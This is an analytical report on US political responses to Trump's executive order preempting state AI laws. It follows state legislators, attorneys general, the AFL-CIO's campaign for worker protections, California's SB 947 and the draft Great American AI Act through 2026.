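The largest bipartisan letters came before the order and opposed a proposed moratorium in Congress on state AI regulation. In May 2025, attorneys general from 40 states and territories asked congressional leaders not to block such regulation for ten years, according to Bedayn (2025) in *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states made the same request. They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The legislators wanted to be able to address harms including job displacement, deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination, StateScoop reported.

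Not all of these people opposed every form of preemption. The June letter was about a very broad ban with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Brad Carson, whose advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized the letter, said there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework.

The attorneys general wrote to Congress again on 25 November, this time with 36 signatories, including some from Republican-led states such as Idaho, Mississippi and South Carolina. The National Association of Attorneys General listed the state laws they were defending, on subjects such as explicit deepfakes, voter deception, algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls. None of the listed laws was specifically about work.

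On 9 December, two days before Trump signed the order, 164 legislators from 28 states sent a letter urging the Commerce Department to release the leftover BEAD funds, which they said Congress had meant the states to have. The letter was about money, so legislators could sign it without having any opinion about AI. Texas and North Carolina each expected more than $1 billion. Only 20 of the signers were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds*, although some Republicans in Congress also wanted their states to keep the money.

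Five national associations representing state legislatures, state governments, cities, mayors and state technology officers responded to the order on 19 December. In their *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* (NASCIO, 2025), they warned that Trump was creating uncertainty about federal funding and risked "costly litigation." They asked him to reconsider and to work with them on a "strong, unified framework" through an intergovernmental working group.

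So the associations didn't reject a national policy, and they wanted a say in it. Their statement listed "support the workforce" among the things state laws do, between protecting children and promoting mental health. The phrase could just as easily mean training courses as limits on employers.

At the end of December, 84 legislators from 25 states signed a bipartisan letter calling the order "a direct threat to the safety of our constituents" (Eng, 2025, *CT state legislators sign multistate letter condemning Trump order on artificial intelligence*). That was about a third as many as had opposed the moratorium in June, though the holidays may partly explain the lower number.

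The number of state legislators objecting rose again in June 2026, when Congress returned to the subject. A draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states urged Congress to reject that provision, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). State legislators may have taken a possible act of Congress more seriously than an executive order, which would have been sensible given the difference in legal force.

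### California and Connecticut

The AFL-CIO had promised to support states that challenged Trump in court, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the day after the signing that it was too early to sue. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said in KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. His office had been willing to sue the administration over other matters, and had done so 49 times that year.

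Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned in November that his state would sue if Trump signed the draft order. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order.

On 18 December, Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing an FCC inquiry, begun in September, that raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

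Newsom eventually came much closer to labor's position on worker protection. SB 947, the successor to the bill he had vetoed, bars employers from relying solely on automated decision systems to fire or discipline workers. It also requires human oversight and verification when such systems assist with those decisions, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney). Newsom signed it along with other AI bills, according to *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026). *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the new worker protections on 30 September 2026.

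The new laws also limit how employers can use AI to watch workers or override their decisions. Johnson (2026) judged in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had got most of their agenda. The laws support the AFL-CIO's argument better than anything Newsom said about Trump, because California kept its authority to regulate and used it, a year later than the unions wanted, to give workers a protection that federal law doesn't provide.

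From the start, Connecticut's Democratic leaders criticized the order in terms similar to the AFL-CIO's. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order* (2025), Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff said the order was about "enriching millionaires and billionaires at the expense of working people." Senate President Martin Looney listed workers first among the people state AI standards protect and said Connecticut would press ahead with regulation.

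*Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Connecticut had required employers that use employment-related AI systems to tell workers and job applicants that they are interacting with AI. This meets part of the AFL-CIO's demand for transparency, though disclosure alone doesn't give workers a way to appeal.

Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, sided with Trump. Its representative Chris Davis argued in *White House Moves to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) that special state rules would drive investors elsewhere and that a national framework would put Connecticut companies "on a level playing field." The association also thought the state's existing discrimination laws dealt with many of the concerns about AI.

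### Republicans on both sides

Many Republicans who opposed the order were defending their states' authority, or Congress's. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that only Congress could preempt state laws. But he didn't expect a fight, because he thought his plans were "very consistent" with what Trump was encouraging states to do. According to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*, his proposals covered deepfakes, the use of people's likenesses, and protections for children. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah would have preferred an order that left state laws alone, and he too talked about children and families.

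In Ohio, Republican state senator Louis Blessing and a Democratic colleague introduced a resolution condemning the order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s artificial intelligence order gets bipartisan pushback in Ohio*, Blessing called the order "blatantly unconstitutional" and warned that future presidents of either party could use the same method to "steamroll" legislatures and courts. That objection does not depend on any particular view about rules for employers.

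Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri took a position closer to labor's. *Trump's Bid to Wipe Out State AI Laws Could Impact Your Job* (Urwin, 2025) reports that he opposed preemption in the defense bill and had introduced a bipartisan bill to make companies and government agencies share data on how AI affects their workforces. The data would show whether the AFL-CIO is right about job losses, but sharing it wouldn't prevent them.

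The order's supporters warned that state rules would help China catch up in AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had introduced the moratorium in the Senate, stood beside Trump at the signing. Some Democrats also supported preemption, including Governor Polis of Colorado. Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, a Republican, agreed with Trump that the federal government should set AI rules, and his chamber refused to advance DeSantis's bill, Levy reported. Perez's position is coherent if AI is a national matter, but DeSantis made the good point that the federal government wasn't acting.

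The White House also had some success in Utah. It sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill modeled on California's and New York's laws for AI developers, and the bill stalled. Levy found little sign that other states were backing away from AI regulation. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement for AI developers almost unanimously.

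Trump's influence may therefore be greatest in states that his party controls, which are often states where unions are weak and the AFL-CIO would struggle to pass labor rules anyway. In Florida, the Republican argument was about chatbots, children and who should regulate them. DeSantis could have won it without giving workers any new rights against employers that use software to fire them.

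## What the AFL-CIO did after condemning the order

The AFL-CIO promised to support states that challenged the order in court, but it had few chances to do so over the next year. By early December 2026, no evidence had turned up that the federation had filed a lawsuit or friend-of-the-court brief over a state AI law or given a state any other legal help, though it may have helped privately.

The obvious case for the AFL-CIO to join was xAI's suit over Colorado's AI law, because the law covered hiring and the Justice Department had sided with xAI. But Colorado was already moving to replace the law. Legislators met in August 2025 to rewrite it but instead postponed it to June 2026. A group convened by Governor Polis then drafted a replacement that would take effect in January 2027. The original law "will never be enforced," according to the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green. A union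 brief would have defended a statute that the governor wanted to get rid of, so the federation's apparent absence from the case is weak evidence that it broke its promise.

### Pressure on state legislatures

The federation put more visible effort into state legislatures, where it had started organizing before Trump signed the order. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), by August 2025 it had a task force of state labor leaders and was planning model bills, which legislators in several states can introduce with few changes. In an email to supporters that fall, the AFL-CIO said the task force would "lead the fight for strong AI safety laws" in the states. It is unclear how many states have used the model bills. If many did, the bills would partly address the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, since an employer could follow similar rules in each state.

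Rob Atkinson, head of the industry-aligned Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the newspaper that the AFL-CIO's efforts would slow wage and economic growth. He argued that progress often comes from technology that replaces workers such as elevator operators. His objection is reasonable when applied to laws that preserve jobs a machine could do. It applies much less to a bill like California's, which would still let employers automate jobs but would require a person to check before software fired someone.

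In early February 2026 Shuler held a press conference at the California State Capitol with the heads of the California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina state federations. They criticized Governor Newsom's veto of the dismissal bill and warned that candidates who wanted workers' support would have to back AI guardrails, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. Republicans controlled the legislatures in Iowa, Georgia and North Carolina, so the AFL-CIO apparently wanted its campaign to reach beyond Democratic states.

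The AFL-CIO's clearest successes in 2026 still came in Democratic states. Around Labor Day, California unions publicly urged Governor Newsom to sign new workplace protections (CBS News, *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*, 2026). By the end of September he had signed SB 947, which requires a human check on dismissals, and Connecticut had already adopted a notice rule for employers. Colorado, however, abandoned its original AI law.

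It is unclear how much the federation contributed to the California law. Its state body had sponsored the 2025 bill, Shuler went to the capital to complain about the veto, and Newsom, a potential presidential candidate, signed a successor less than eight months later. That timing is consistent with union pressure, but changes to the bill may also have mattered, because Newsom had objected mainly to the first bill's breadth.

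Shuler planned to continue this approach. In a June interview with Semafor's Eleanor Mueller, she said the states were "really where the game is" because little was happening at the federal level. She wanted the federation's local labor councils to send members to their state legislatures, as she said they had done in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York.

### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

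The federation couldn't ignore Congress because, unlike the order, Congress can override state laws. In March 2026, the White House used its legislative framework to ask Congress to do so. The framework left out workplace safety and protection from discrimination by AI, Bloomberg Government reported.

The AFL-CIO and 39 other groups responded in late April with a letter to Congress, according to *Unions Ask Congress To Enact Worker-Friendly AI Legislation* (Elletson, 2026). The letter is the federation's most direct statement on the order that is still easy to find. The signers wrote that the order "purports to block states from protecting their own residents," and that the framework would "severely curtail" states' ability to regulate AI.

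The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the signers, including the AFT, the CWA, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the public employees' union AFSCME, and the United Food and Commercial Workers. SAG-AFTRA, which had supported the framework, didn't sign.

On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

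For three years, the draft would preempt any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models." It would not preempt generally applicable laws, common law remedies or laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In place of the state rules, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits.

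If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the draft would also require the employer to disclose that in its 60-day notice, describe the AI involved, estimate the share of job losses due to it and list any retraining. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and examine aid for displaced workers. These provisions would give workers more information, but not a human review of a dismissal or a way to appeal it, which the AFL-CIO had asked for in October 2025.

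The AFL-CIO opposed the draft Great American AI Act. I haven't found its own statement, but AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* reports that Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA issued a joint statement "echoing the statement of the AFL-CIO." They called the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry" and gave it a "hard no."

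On 18 June more than 100 organizations sent Congress a longer argument, which the advocacy group Demand Progress published. AFSCME, the AFT, the CWA, SEIU and the San Francisco Labor Council signed it. The national AFL-CIO isn't listed, but its absence probably isn't significant because it had already publicly opposed the draft.

The signers argued that developing AI couldn't be clearly separated from deploying it. If a state forbids a model to help someone build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model not to, and could then say that the state is regulating development. They cited a California child safety bill on chatbot deployment, which critics said would force companies to change how they trained their models. Even a weak claim of this kind could discourage a state attorney general with a small budget from bringing a case, according to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great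 American AI Act* (2026).

This argument holds for rules about what a model may produce, but most of the AFL-CIO's workplace agenda doesn't regulate that. An employer can have a manager review a dismissal, or tell applicants that software will rank them, without anyone changing the model. California's SB 947 and Connecticut's notice rule would therefore probably have survived. A rule against biased hiring software is more vulnerable, since the developer might have to retrain the model to comply.

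Writers and performers had more to lose. Trahan's office said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring AI companies to disclose summaries of their training data. Creative workers can use those summaries to find out whether a company has trained on their work. Accounts differ on whether the draft would also have replaced Illinois's safety law for large developers. Demand Progress wrote that supporters had pitched the draft as a federal replacement for such laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner reported that the Illinois law would stand.

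The unions were right that the draft would take power from the states, but Weingarten and Nelson's phrase "at the expense of American workers" is too broad. The draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The better reason for the AFL-CIO to oppose it was that Congress, after barring states from one kind of AI law, might extend the ban to others or renew it after three years.

Unions weren't the only opponents. On the day of the draft's release, the House Democrats' commission on AI, which the April letter had urged to listen to members with labor expertise, declined to support it, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026)). Republican Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter," and the technology trade group NetChoice objected to the audits. Because the draft had critics in both parties and the technology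 industry, labor's opposition may not have been decisive.

In July, House members from both parties introduced a separate bill with the audit and transparency report provisions from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The signers of the June letter had asked Congress to consider such measures without preemption. By mid-September, Congress was still divided on AI regulation and expected no vote soon (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). There has been no sign of a vote on the Great American AI Act since.

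Unions can also win some protections through bargaining instead of legislation. Shuler pointed to the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas, which got casinos to give workers advance notice of new technology. The order doesn't apply to contracts like that. Anne Lofaso, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, told Bloomberg Government that such concessions create political pressure to extend the same rights to other workers. But employers have been asking for contract language that preserves their right to use AI, and most workers have no union to bargain for them.

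### AI in the 2026 elections

On 28 April Shuler told the National Press Club that unregulated AI was "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime." Ryan (2026) reported in *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says* that labor would make guardrails on AI a key issue in the midterms. Shuler promised to press both parties, saying, "We don't care if you're Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump."

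The evidence for job losses had become somewhat stronger since the federation launched its initiative. Revelio Labs, a labor market analytics company, found that industries more exposed to AI had lost a disproportionate number of entry-level jobs, according to Bloomberg Government. But this correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the losses, much less that AI is the biggest threat in a lifetime.

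Shuler relied more on a survey and on stories from individual workplaces. The AFL-CIO had surveyed more than 1,200 workers, and 95 percent said employers shouldn't use AI for hiring, firing or setting pay. The federation ran the survey itself, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution. The respondents' view also goes further than the federation's own policy, which would let employers use software in these decisions if a human reviewed them. Her most serious story, according to the National Press Club's account, was about an Amazon worker with back pain who died at work after an algorithm denied a reassignment. Blaming the software for that death would require independent evidence.

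The federation held its national convention in Minneapolis in June, a few days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. Delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between working people and "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits at all cost," Axios reported. *Major resolutions passed by AFL-CIO reflect strong, growing labor movement* (Harrison, 2026) reports that a resolution on industrial policy also called for AI guardrails. The federation didn't invite potential 2028 presidential candidates, to avoid making the event too political, but its leaders criticized several of them.

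AI became an issue in the midterms. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026), Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman from Virginia, compared preemption to NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement that many workers blame for the loss of factory jobs. He wrote that he saw a deep divide between the public and the powerful over AI. This was his impression from the campaign trail, not a measure of what voters cared about.

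Much of the public anger was about data centers, which can raise electricity bills and use a lot of water. Trump said in October that towns refusing them were choosing poverty, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), an article in the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden. In the magazine's view, Democrats had picked up on the hostility to AI and data centers much earlier than Republicans. Voters angry about a nearby data center may never have heard of preemption, so it is hard to tell whether the federation's argument about state laws changed any votes.

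### Data centers and disagreement within labor

The unions also disagreed about data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to pause data center construction until federal safeguards were in place. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants backed the bill, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026).

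The building trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers, wanted the work. Hsu and Martin (2026) reported in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that these unions were already benefiting from the AI boom in September.

The AFL-CIO took the building trades' side on the moratorium. After a debate at the convention, it decided to support data centers that have the community's consent, pay their fair share, use water and electricity carefully, and provide union jobs. When Mueller asked, Shuler said she would not support a moratorium.

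Separately, some union leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from their own members, Arria reported. An AFT member, for example, could reasonably worry that the union will go easy on the AI companies it works with.

Neither dispute seems to have weakened union opposition to preemption much. Weingarten's union works with AI companies and Nelson's wants to stop data center construction, yet both leaders signed the same statement against the Great American AI Act. Unions can disagree about how much AI to build and still agree that states should be able to regulate how employers use it. SAG-AFTRA's support for the White House framework was a split more relevant to preemption.

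The building trades' position is less clear. None of their national unions signed the April or June letter, though many belong to the AFL-CIO, which signed the April one. They had little to gain from preemption itself, since Trump had told his advisers to leave most state laws on data center infrastructure in place. The Great American AI Act offered them little more than a report on obstacles to building such infrastructure. The White House framework might appeal to them more because it combined preemption with faster permits for data centers.
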